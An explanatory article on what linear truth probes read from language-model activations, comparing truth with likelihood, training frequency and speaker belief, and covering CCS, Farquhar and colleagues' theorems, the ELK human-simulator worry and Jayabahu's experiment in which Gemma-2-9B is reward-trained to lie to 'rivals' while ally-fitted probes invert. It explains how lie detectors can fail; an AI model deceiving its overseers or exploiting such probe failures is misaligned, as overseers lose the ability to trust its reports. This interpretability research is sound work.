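# What truth probes detect: truth, likely wording, training-data frequency or a speaker's belief

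## What truth probes are and what else they might read

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. Its input is a list of numbers that the model computed while processing the statement, rather than the text itself. Its output is a score that should be high for a true statement and low for a false one.

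Researchers want truth probes because a model's answers are a poor guide to the information it holds. Samuel Marks, then a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University, gave an example in a talk at Arize AI's *Community Paper Reading* on November 8, 2023 (transcribed by Welsh in *The Geometry of Truth*). He had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, what to expect from a date with a Sagittarius, and got a cheerful list of character traits. When he asked whether any of it was true, he got the reply that horoscopes are not real. A working truth probe would have flagged the first answer without the second question.

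Published probes often separate simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly. It is much less clear which property they detect, because in most of the statements researchers use, the true version is also the likelier wording, the more common claim and the one its writer believes. A probe could detect any of these properties and score equally well.

### From text to activations

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the process with the unfinished sentence "Mike Trout plays for the". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (five here), and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, sixty in the LLaMA model that Levinstein and Herrmann studied. Each layer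 updates every token's vector using that vector and those of the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the vector for "the" to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "Angels", Trout's baseball team, should get a high one. To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next in a vast collection of documents.

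The numbers in the vectors are called activations. They depend on the text the model is processing, whereas the parameters are fixed after training. In most current models, each layer computes a change to the vector it receives and adds that change to the vector. The running total for a given token is called the residual stream, and a probe usually reads it just after one chosen layer. The probe therefore receives a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

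Probes read the end of a statement because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones. In "The earth is round", only the vector over "round" can carry a summary of the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, the paper behind Marks's talk, used the activations over the closing full stop, at layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B. Researchers usually choose the layer by how well probes perform there. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used the earliest layer at which a probe did best on held-out data, which for most probes was somewhere in the middle of the model.

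### How a probe finds its direction

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, written θ·x, where x is the activation and θ the list of weights. Many probes also add a constant. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), then turns the sum s into a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a statement by how far along that direction its activation lies. Researchers call this the truth direction because they hope it represents truth.

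There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs are as close as possible to 1 for the statements labelled true and 0 for those labelled false. The other method averages the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺ and those of the false ones to get μ⁻, then sets θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2). The direction is then (2, −1), and the midpoint of the two averages is (2, 1.5). If a new statement has activation (3, 0), subtracting the midpoint gives (1, −1.5). The weighted sum is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1.5) = 3.5, and σ(3.5) is about 0.97, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

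The two methods can find different directions even when they classify nearly every statement the same way. If another feature varies across the data, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. This helps it classify the training data but, as Marks and Tegmark point out, the tilted direction may no longer be the one along which the model encodes truth.

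The labels are the only information about truth that either procedure uses. As Levinstein and Herrmann put it, the probe most directly learns to predict the label, and any other property that coincides with the label will let it do so equally well.

Researchers score a probe by testing it on statements it did not train on. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80 percent of a dataset, then tested on the remaining 20 percent and on entirely different datasets. Besides accuracy, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A probe that scores 0 ranks every false item above every true one, so it reliably detects something that varies inversely with truth.

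A probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors. In *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models, the truth direction's AUROC on 200 held-out statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models, with a median of 0.96. At a threshold that let through only 1 percent of false statements, the median model's truth direction also rejected half of the true ones.

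### The usual statements, and why they come in pairs

Much of this research uses a few sets of simple sentences. Marks and Tegmark built their best-known set from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false sentence for each city, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". A second set pairs Spanish words with right or wrong English translations, such as 'imaginar' with 'to imagine' (right) and 'silla' with 'neighbor' (wrong, since it means 'chair'). A third compares numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Negated versions of the first two sets add "not" to the sentences.

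Marks and Tegmark sampled countries for the false sentences at the rates they occur in the true ones. Otherwise, a probe might have learned that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. They kept only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and a name no other city on the list shared. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted the ambiguous ones. Even so, one of their sample true sentences puts Sevastopol in Ukraine, which the Russian government has disputed since 2014. *Social Priors*, from October 2026, took its truth direction from these city and translation sentences and their negations, 354 statements of each kind.

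The other common format starts from questions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) answered yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" both ways. Each question gives a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, which makes one true and the other false.

Pairing is meant to hold everything constant except whether the answer is right. If all the true sentences were about cats and all the false ones about dogs, a probe could succeed by detecting cats. When the data include both answers to the same question, the topic, the length and most of the wording cancel out. The two texts in a pair still differ in that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues removed this difference by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and doing the same for the "No" texts.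 The two groups then no longer form separate clusters, and any consistent difference left within the pairs ought to be the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers trained their probe without labels, requiring only that its two outputs for a pair add up to 1 and clearly favour one answer, so they relied on the pairing, instead of labels, to isolate that difference.

But the swap that makes a sentence false also changes other things. Replacing "Iraq" with "China" in a sentence about Baghdad makes the sentence less probable, rarer in print, and something few people would write in earnest. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, at r = 0.85 across the city sentences and r = 0.95 across the Spanish translations, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A probe that measured only likelihood would therefore seem to detect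 truth very well on the translations.

### Who raised the doubt

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in June 2023 that a truth probe may learn a property that only coincides with truth in its training data. Image classifiers have a similar problem. A classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand may learn to detect grass and sand, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. They argued that truth probes are more exposed to this problem than animal classifiers, because researchers can train them only on sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Many properties coincide with truth over such sentences, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". Incorrect labels add to the problem. One of the datasets they reused, compiled by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, contained the sentence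 that humans have five senses. When a label follows a popular simplification like this one, a probe that detects common belief matches the label better than a probe that detects truth.

In his talk, Marks showed how true and false statements separate into two clusters as they pass through a model's layers. He did not yet want to claim that the clusters represented truth and falsehood. He raised a related hypothesis to test, that they might instead reflect how likely a statement was to appear in training data. Marks and Tegmark maintain in their paper that their results on negated sentences and on a set of likely and unlikely non-factual text rule this out. They do not claim to have ruled out common belief, because their statements are all simple and uncontroversial and so cannot be used to distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

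In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (December 2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raised another possibility, that a probe might read the knowledge of a character the model is simulating. They expected methods that work without labels to keep having trouble telling a character's knowledge from the model's own.

Later papers repeat the caveat. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says that probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and objective fact. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which uses truth probes to study personas, acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

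### Four rivals to truth

These doubts concern different things. To state them precisely, we use c for the claim that the probe scores and t for the text before it.

On the local completion hypothesis, the probe measures P(c | t), the probability of c as a continuation of t. Anyone with access to the model can compute this by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in c, each given everything before it. The result changes with t. For example, "The Earth is flat" is an improbable next sentence in a geology textbook but a probable one after a page of flat-earth argument.

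Under the training-frequency hypothesis, the probe reads how often the claim, or text like it, appeared in the training data. This frequency does not depend on t, because a prompt cannot change what was in a finished training corpus. When there is no preceding text, the claim's frequency and the probability the model gives it tend to rise and fall together, because a model that learns to predict its corpus gives high probability to what the corpus often contains. They diverge when a context makes a rare claim likely or a common one unlikely.

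According to the writer-belief hypothesis, the probe detects whether the current author or persona would consider c true. Tracking this could help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that some speakers are consistently more truthful than others, and uses a toy dataset in which each text makes two claims in a row that tend to be reliable or unreliable together. A model that infers from the first claim whether the text is reliable can better predict the second. In real documents, such a model may infer a fact about the source, such as whether its author is accurate, honest or from a certain school of thought.

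A writer's belief can differ from what the writer says. In one of their test sets, von Klinski and colleagues give the model a persona with a mistaken belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", and add that she may or may not voice it. Such a persona can write the correct product and still disbelieve it.

The last hypothesis, the quoted-speaker hypothesis, is that the probe reads whether a person named or quoted in the text believes c is true. Farquhar and colleagues wrote a prompt that includes both a named person's opinion and the writer's. It says that Alice thinks a film review is positive (or negative), and then the writer continues with "I think it is", followed by one answer or the other. When Alice and the writer disagree, a probe that reads Alice's opinion and one that reads the writer's give opposite scores.

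The four do not exhaust the field, and a probe may read a mixture of several, or of one and truth.

"Truth" can also mean either a fact about the world or a model's default belief. A fact about the world, such as Baghdad being in Iraq, does not depend on any model. A default belief is the answer that a model gives consistently as the ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. To establish it, von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question under a plain "helpful assistant" instruction. They discarded every question on which the assistant's answer disagreed with the facts, so truth and default belief agree by construction in their data. Elsewhere the two can differ, because the model has learned an error or has no settled answer. The activations may also contain more than the default belief. Burns and colleagues' probes answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average,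 against 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. But no probe can recover a fact that left no trace in the model. Labels based on facts about the world are therefore a good stand-in for what the model has learned only when the facts are easy.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for six short texts. The probe scores the claim in italics. A dash means the text mentions nobody whose belief could matter.

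| Text | Truth | Local completion | Training frequency | Writer belief | Quoted speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat-earther's blog: "Another week of exposing the globe hoax. Once again: *the Earth is flat*." | low | high | low | high | – |
| A flat-earther in an exam: "I am sure the Earth is flat, but I need this grade, so here is the textbook answer. *The Earth is round*." | high | high | high | low | – |
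| A writer contradicts his brother: "My brother says the Earth is flat. He is wrong. *The Earth is round*." | high | high | high | high | low |
| A popular misconception: "*Humans use only ten percent of their brains*." | low | high | high | high | – |
| An obscure fact: "*The 700th prime number is 5279*." | high | low | low | high | – |
| An ordinary true sentence: "*The city of Baghdad is in Iraq*." | high | high | high | high | – |

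Any two columns differ in at least one row, so in principle the right texts can distinguish all five hypotheses. The last row is the kind of sentence that fills the standard training sets, and it can't distinguish any of them. Local completion and training frequency differ only on the blog, the one text here whose context makes a rare claim likely, so it would be hard to separate them using bare statements. Only the brother row tests the quoted-speaker hypothesis. To decide between truth and one rival, researchers need a conflict set, meaning test data in which the two predict opposite scores for every item. For training frequency, a collection of popular misconceptions and rarely mentioned facts would be a conflict set.

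For "the Earth is flat", the table counts earnest assertions and compares them with those of the opposite claim, because people often write the sentence in order to deny it and a bare count of the string could be high. The prime number sentence gets low marks for likelihood and frequency because it is compared with everyday sentences. If it were compared instead with a false version ending in 5281, a probe that tracked likelihood or frequency should give the two nearly the same score, while one that tracked truth should show a clear gap. There might also be no gap if the model has not learned which number is right, and a low score would then reflect the model's ignorance more than anything about the probe.

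## Why true and false pairs do not settle what a probe reads

A short derivation shows how much each property that differs between true and false statements contributes to the direction of the mean-difference (or mass-mean) probe.

Assume that an activation is a sum of features. Each feature i has a fixed vector vᵢ and a value fᵢ that changes from statement to statement:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

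Averaging over the true statements leaves the vectors as they are and replaces each value with its average among true statements. Averaging over the false statements does the same with their values. The probe's direction is therefore

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Δ₁v₁ + Δ₂v₂ + Δ₃v₃ + …

where Δᵢ is the average of fᵢ among the true statements minus its average among the false ones. A feature with the same average in both groups drops out. Every other feature enters the direction in proportion to its Δ, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

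Contrast pairs do not settle what a probe reads, because the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the true and false averages. Pairing removes features that both statements share, such as topic, from that difference. The likelihood of the wording differs within a pair, so it remains.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two features, truth and likelihood, and each has a value of +1 or −1. Half the statements are true and half are likely. The two features' vectors are at right angles, with length 1 for truth and 2 for likelihood. Their values have a correlation of 0.9, so they agree on 95 percent of statements.

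Truth averages +1 among true statements and −1 among false ones, so its Δ is 2. Likelihood averages +0.9 and −0.9, so its Δ is 1.8. The direction is 2v_T + 1.8v_L, where v_T and v_L are the vectors for truth and likelihood. A statement with truth value t and likelihood value l scores 2 × 1² × t + 1.8 × 2² × l, or 2t + 7.2l. If truth and likelihood were uncorrelated in the training set, the second term would be zero and the score would be 2t.

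| Statement | Share of training set (correlation 0.9) | Score after training at correlation 0.9 | Score after training at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and likely | 47.5% | +9.2 | +2 |
| True but unlikely | 2.5% | −5.2 | +2 |
| False but likely | 2.5% | +5.2 | −2 |
| False and unlikely | 47.5% | −9.2 | −2 |

With its threshold at zero, the first probe classifies 95 percent of statements correctly and gets every exception wrong. Its accuracy on a random held-out sample would also be 95 percent. On a conflict set made only of the exceptions, its AUROC would be 0.

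Likelihood affects the score more than truth does here, even though truth matches the labels better, because the length of a feature's vector counts twice, once in the probe's direction and once in the activation it scores. A true but unlikely statement gets a negative score whenever the correlation exceeds the squared length of v_T divided by the squared length of v_L, which is 0.25 in this example. Cutting the correlation from 0.9 to 0.3 would still leave a probe that fails the conflict set. The correlations that Marks and Tegmark measured between truth and log probability are far above 0.25, but the vector lengths depend on the model and the layer and can't be determined from a dataset.

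Logistic regression would do better on this example. Truth alone separates all the statements, so the 5 percent of exceptions can move the regression's weights towards v_T. At a correlation of 1 there are no exceptions. The true statements are all at v_T + v_L and the false ones are all at the opposite point, so v_T, v_L and any positive combination of the two classify them perfectly.

A balanced training set does not fully protect a mean-difference probe either, if the vectors overlap. Suppose the correlation is still 0, but v_L is now at 60 degrees to v_T, so that v_T·v_L = 1. The probe's direction is 2v_T, yet a true but unlikely statement scores 2 − 2 = 0, and so does a false but likely one. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel this kind of interference.

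### Consistency in place of labels

Burns and colleagues did without labels partly because people cannot label claims that they are unable to check. In their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), the probe outputs p⁺ for the "Yes" text of a pair and p⁻ for the "No" text, and training minimises the average of two terms over all the questions:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

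The consistency term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term adds a penalty that shrinks as the smaller output approaches 0. The loss, written as consistency plus confidence, is 0 + 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0 + 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.64 + 0.81 for 0.9 and 0.9. To answer a question, the trained probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and picks "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false, so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

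The researchers hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy these constraints. A "Yes" and a "No" to the same question can both be polite or about cats, but they cannot both be right. An encouraging early result came from putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the test question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

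A year later, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the constraints do not single out truth. For any yes/no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs h(q) for the "Yes" text and 1 − h(q) for the "No" text. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answer to every question is h(q).

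The second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues shows that any probe can be turned into one that has exactly the same loss but whose answers follow any chosen property g. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with g, the new probe replaces both outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 minus their value. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, so they used a symmetric version, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and gives 0.01 in both cases.

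Both theorems concern which functions the loss permits. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems do not establish that a linear probe can express these functions or that training would find them. A linear probe can follow h only if the activations contain a direction that encodes whether the answer matches h. One might expect models to encode this for facts but not for arbitrary properties.

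Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested an arbitrary property by taking film reviews with the label "positive" or "negative" at the end and adding "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. On the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other unlabelled methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on the sentiment of the review. Many CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 percent accuracy. Inserting a character's opinion of the film had a similar effect.

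Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued from probability theory that coherence cannot isolate truth. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. "True and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as "true". This argument has less force against CCS, because CCS compares a sentence with its negation, not with the claim that the sentence is false or lacks P. If nobody has an opinion on a claim, neither the claim nor its negation is commonly believed, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would output 0 for both and have a consistency loss of 1. On uncontroversial statements, though, one member of each pair is both true and commonly believed, so the consistency loss is 0.

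### Why CCS worked as well as it did

The high accuracy of many CCS probes may come mainly from the confidence term in the loss, which Burns and colleagues added to block a trivial solution, rather than from the consistency term. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B and removed one term of the loss at a time. On the city statements, accuracy was 99 percent with the full loss, 98 percent with the confidence term alone, and 70 percent with the consistency term alone. On film reviews, the figures were 87, 81 and 60 percent.

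Schouten and Bloem explain this geometrically. To push its outputs towards 0 or 1, the probe needs a direction along which the activations lie far apart, so the confidence term favours directions of high variance, whatever they encode. In the worked example, these are the features with long vectors. This is why CCS works well when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, and why adding "Banana" and "Shed" could make it fail.

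They proposed a replacement that measures consistency relative to variance. If a feature takes opposite values in the two members of a pair, adding their activations cancels it, so the method looks for directions along which these sums vary much less than the activations themselves. It scores and ranks these directions, which lets a researcher see whether the pairs isolate one feature or several.

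One direction stood out for Amazon product reviews, but two did for COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning about causes and effects. COPA's top direction predicted the right answer only 53 percent of the time, and when Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the strongest scores, they found that it tracked sentiment. For instance, the options after "The host served dinner to his guests" are that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The second direction predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time. The options in COPA's pairs thus differed in sentiment as well as correctness, and sentiment was the more prominent difference.

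The number of probes that work is a poor guide to the number of features. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) trained CCS probes over 20 rounds, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92 to 91 percent after the first round. Roger concluded that there were many truth-like features and that the one corresponding to the model's beliefs might be hard to find.

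One of the developers of CCS replied that the 20 probes might all be detecting the same thing. If two groups of points lie far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions will separate them. Roger gave a simple example in the discussion. If every true statement is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate alone is a perfect classifier. Roger's own data support the reply, since removing only the mean-difference direction from the activations reduced the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression to about 50 percent. To show that two probes detect different features, researchers would need statements that the probes classify differently.

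### Is truth simpler than what a human would say?

Many directions can separate the true statements from the false ones in the training data, and training selects one of them. Defenders of truth probes can argue that it should select truth if truth is the simplest or most prominent feature, but Farquhar and colleagues saw no theoretical reason to expect this.

The best-known form of the opposite worry comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and a second system, the reporter, that answers people's questions using the AI's internal state. People train the reporter on cases where they can check the answers. A reporter that translates what the AI has worked out will get these cases right, but so will a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the security camera would believe.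 The two give different answers only when the person is wrong, for example because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Training labels can't correct the simulator in that case, because the person writing them sees the same picture.

Collin Burns, first author on the CCS paper, discussed this problem soon after the paper appeared in December 2022. He guessed that models of the time represented roughly "what a human would say is true" and nothing beyond it, but he expected a future model with superhuman knowledge to represent actual truth as well. If a prompt contains several very hard questions with correct answers, a good model should predict that the next answer will be correct too, which requires it to represent which answers are correct.

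Burns also thought such a model would represent only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list with a method like CCS and then choose between using questions no human can answer. The "human" feature should give about 50 percent on these questions, while the model's own belief should give a confident answer. Another participant objected that people are often confident when they have been deceived, so a human simulator would be confident too. Burns replied that researchers could pick questions on which people plainly have no opinion.

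Christiano agreed with much of this. If truth has a linear representation, he wrote, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the 2021 report. He doubted whether that would hold once a model understood things that people do not. He cared about how easily one could decode the truth compared with "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss", and he did not find Burns's argument on this point very convincing. He still thought truth was more likely than not to be the simpler of the two, at least for some time past human level. Burns put the probability at 75 to 80 percent, but much of that estimate depended on the possibility of changing the prompt or the training to make truth simpler.

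Christiano was also less impressed by the evidence from CCS. He found it unsurprising that a probe could match the model's own accuracy, because a model about to give an answer should have features in its activations that closely resemble that answer. Burns suspected that CCS worked on current models because the truth of "what a human would say" was close to linear in them. On that view, both the truth hypothesis and the human-simulator hypothesis predict high accuracy on questions that people can check.

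### Perfect aliasing

A probe that separates true from false statements may be reading the answer the model was instructed to give, which researchers can control exactly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) varies this answer in a game. In each trial, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, as in "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt uses a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always stands for the same answer.

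On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always identical, so a probe trained only on these trials will be the same whether the trials are labelled by truth or by prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

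Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false ones to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with truth as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the true bit could still be read from them. A developer who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the true bit or had stopped representing it.

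The second kind of probe was trained on about 700 examples, against 350 for the first, and Jayabahu did not compare them on training sets of equal size. The experiment therefore shows that a linear probe can still recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

The sum-of-features formula may explain why the first probe inverts. On ally trials the correlation between truth and prescribed answer is exactly 1, so the probe's direction contains both vectors at full weight. On rival trials the two vectors have opposite effects on the probe's score, and the longer one has the larger effect. This would fit the pattern across layers. In the models whose probes inverted at the end, probes fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer and reversed the ranking only in later layers, closer to where the model produces its answer.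 These models nearly always gave the prescribed answer, so it was also the most likely continuation, and the local completion hypothesis predicts the same inversion.

Some ally-fitted probes do not invert. They scored 0.815 and 0.969 on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, respectively, that had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. The usual checks do not show whether a probe will invert. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals using 14 differently worded prompts, and compared a probe refitted for each prompt with one fitted only on a reference prompt. For one wording, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

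The prompt in this game states the bit outright, so a probe could succeed by finding a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 of an instructed Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model in this version deceived rivals reliably, so the near-zero scores of the main experiment have been shown only for stated bits. Fitting on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer who has never caught a model lying will not have.

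### When a feature counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if a probe isolated a single feature that matched the facts on every conflict set, that feature might not be the model's belief. They compare the probe to an investor whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The investor makes excellent forecasts just by reversing each tip, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Training likewise adjusts a probe's outputs to reduce the probe's own loss, and the model may make no use of the result. Extreme outputs also do not necessarily mean that the model is confident, because CCS gives a lower loss to 0.99 and 0.01 than to 0.6 and 0.4 even when the model is unsure.

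Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. High accuracy on held-out statements is evidence only for the first. A pattern can meet the first condition without evidence that it meets the second. In Jayabahu's experiment, one direction recovered the true bit perfectly, but adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The third condition is hard to reconcile with how researchers usually score probes. If a model has learned a misconception, a probe for its beliefs should mark the misconception as true, but a test that uses facts as labels will count this as an error.

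In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for belief-like representations. They should be accurate where one would expect the model to be (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and play a part in what the model does (use). Early single-subject probes and consistency checks based on one rule test only parts of this list.

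Some critics deny that there is any belief to find. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots", and Murray Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare model has no notion of truth because it only predicts which words follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, a model whose only task is to predict text may do better if it tracks what is true. They don't claim that models do this, since some tasks do little to reward accurate beliefs, and they think experiments should settle the question.

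Their reply makes a truth feature plausible, but it supports the writer-belief hypothesis just as well, since a writer's beliefs also help to predict the text. A participant in the discussion with Burns asked whether anything would push a model to represent truth itself, rather than the worldview of generally accurate authors. Burns thought a model would probably represent that worldview by default in many settings. But he expected that representing truth would help prediction further in at least some cases, such as the prompt full of hard questions with correct answers.

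## Statement sets in which truth and likely wording come apart

A linear probe can detect a statement's likelihood only if a weighted sum of the model's activations can recover it. The activations may not contain it in that form. A model computes the probability of "China" after "The city of Baghdad is in" from the vector at "in", before "China" appears. Truth probes usually read the activations at the full stop, where the model is predicting what follows the sentence. That prediction doesn't obviously require a record of how improbable the sentence was.

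Models' internal vectors do contain information about how likely a sentence is, as Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They computed the average log probability per token of ordinary sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg, then trained a linear regression to predict it from the vector over each sentence's last token. On three benchmarks of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the regression explained between 51 and 68 percent of the variance across six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Because these sentences are so varied, the result does not show how well the regression would rank two sentences that differ in a single word, as the usual true and false statements do. But it does make likelihood a serious candidate for what truth probes detect.

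The same study also shows that a probe need not measure likelihood, even when likelihood would have helped it in training. Wang and colleagues trained a second linear probe to tell normal sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. These changes make a sentence less likely as well as ungrammatical, so the probe could have learned either property. On the benchmarks, its scores had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 with log probability. It was better than log probability at recognising grammatical sentences and worse at recognising plausible ones. Testing whether the same is true of truth probes requires statements in which truth and likelihood differ.

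### A probe trained on likelihood alone

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset, named "likely", in which the likelihood of the text varies and there are no truth labels for a probe to learn from. It contains 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens that LLaMA-13B wrote without a prompt. The last token of each is either the one the model rated most probable or the one it ranked 100th. One passage, a blurb for a market report on sweaters, ends with "the latent demand outlook for" (likely). Another, a programmer's question, ends with "I have installed python 3.7 together" (unlikely).

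They then tested the probe on true and false statements. Truth and likelihood are positively correlated in the affirmative sets but negatively correlated in the negated sets, because "not" does little to change which word the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

| Statement set | A true example | Correlation of truth with log probability | Expected accuracy of a pure likelihood probe |
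|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Baghdad is in Iraq | 0.85 | 95% |
| Spanish translations | "imaginar" means "to imagine" | 0.95 | over 99% |
| Negated cities | Baghdad is not in China | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated translations | "silla" does not mean "neighbor" | −0.89 | 3% |

The correlations come from Marks and Tegmark, and the accuracies in the last column are calculated from those correlations. The calculation assumes that half the statements are true, that the log probabilities of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, and that the probe's threshold lies halfway between the two curves. The accuracy is Φ(r/√(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

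The probe trained on "likely" roughly followed this pattern. It was accurate on the Spanish translations and did worse than chance on other sets, especially those with negative correlations between truth and likelihood. Probes trained on city sentences and their negations did not follow the pattern, and they also worked on statements about other subjects, including negated ones. When Marks and Tegmark added the negations to the affirmative city sentences in training, average accuracy on the other sets rose. Most of the gain came from the negated translations, which were the worst set in the table for a likelihood probe.

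So these probes' scores cannot have depended only on the local likelihood of the statement. They could still have depended on both truth and likelihood, with truth having the larger effect. A small likelihood component would lower the scores of true but unlikely statements, but it would push few of them below the threshold and so would barely change accuracy.

The choice of training data strongly affects the size of this component. If we put log probabilities on the same scale in each set, the correlation over city sentences and their negations together is the average of 0.85 and −0.63, which is 0.11. For the translations and their negations it is 0.03. A probe trained only on affirmative city sentences learns from data with a correlation of 0.85, and the result on negated translations is no reason to trust such a probe.

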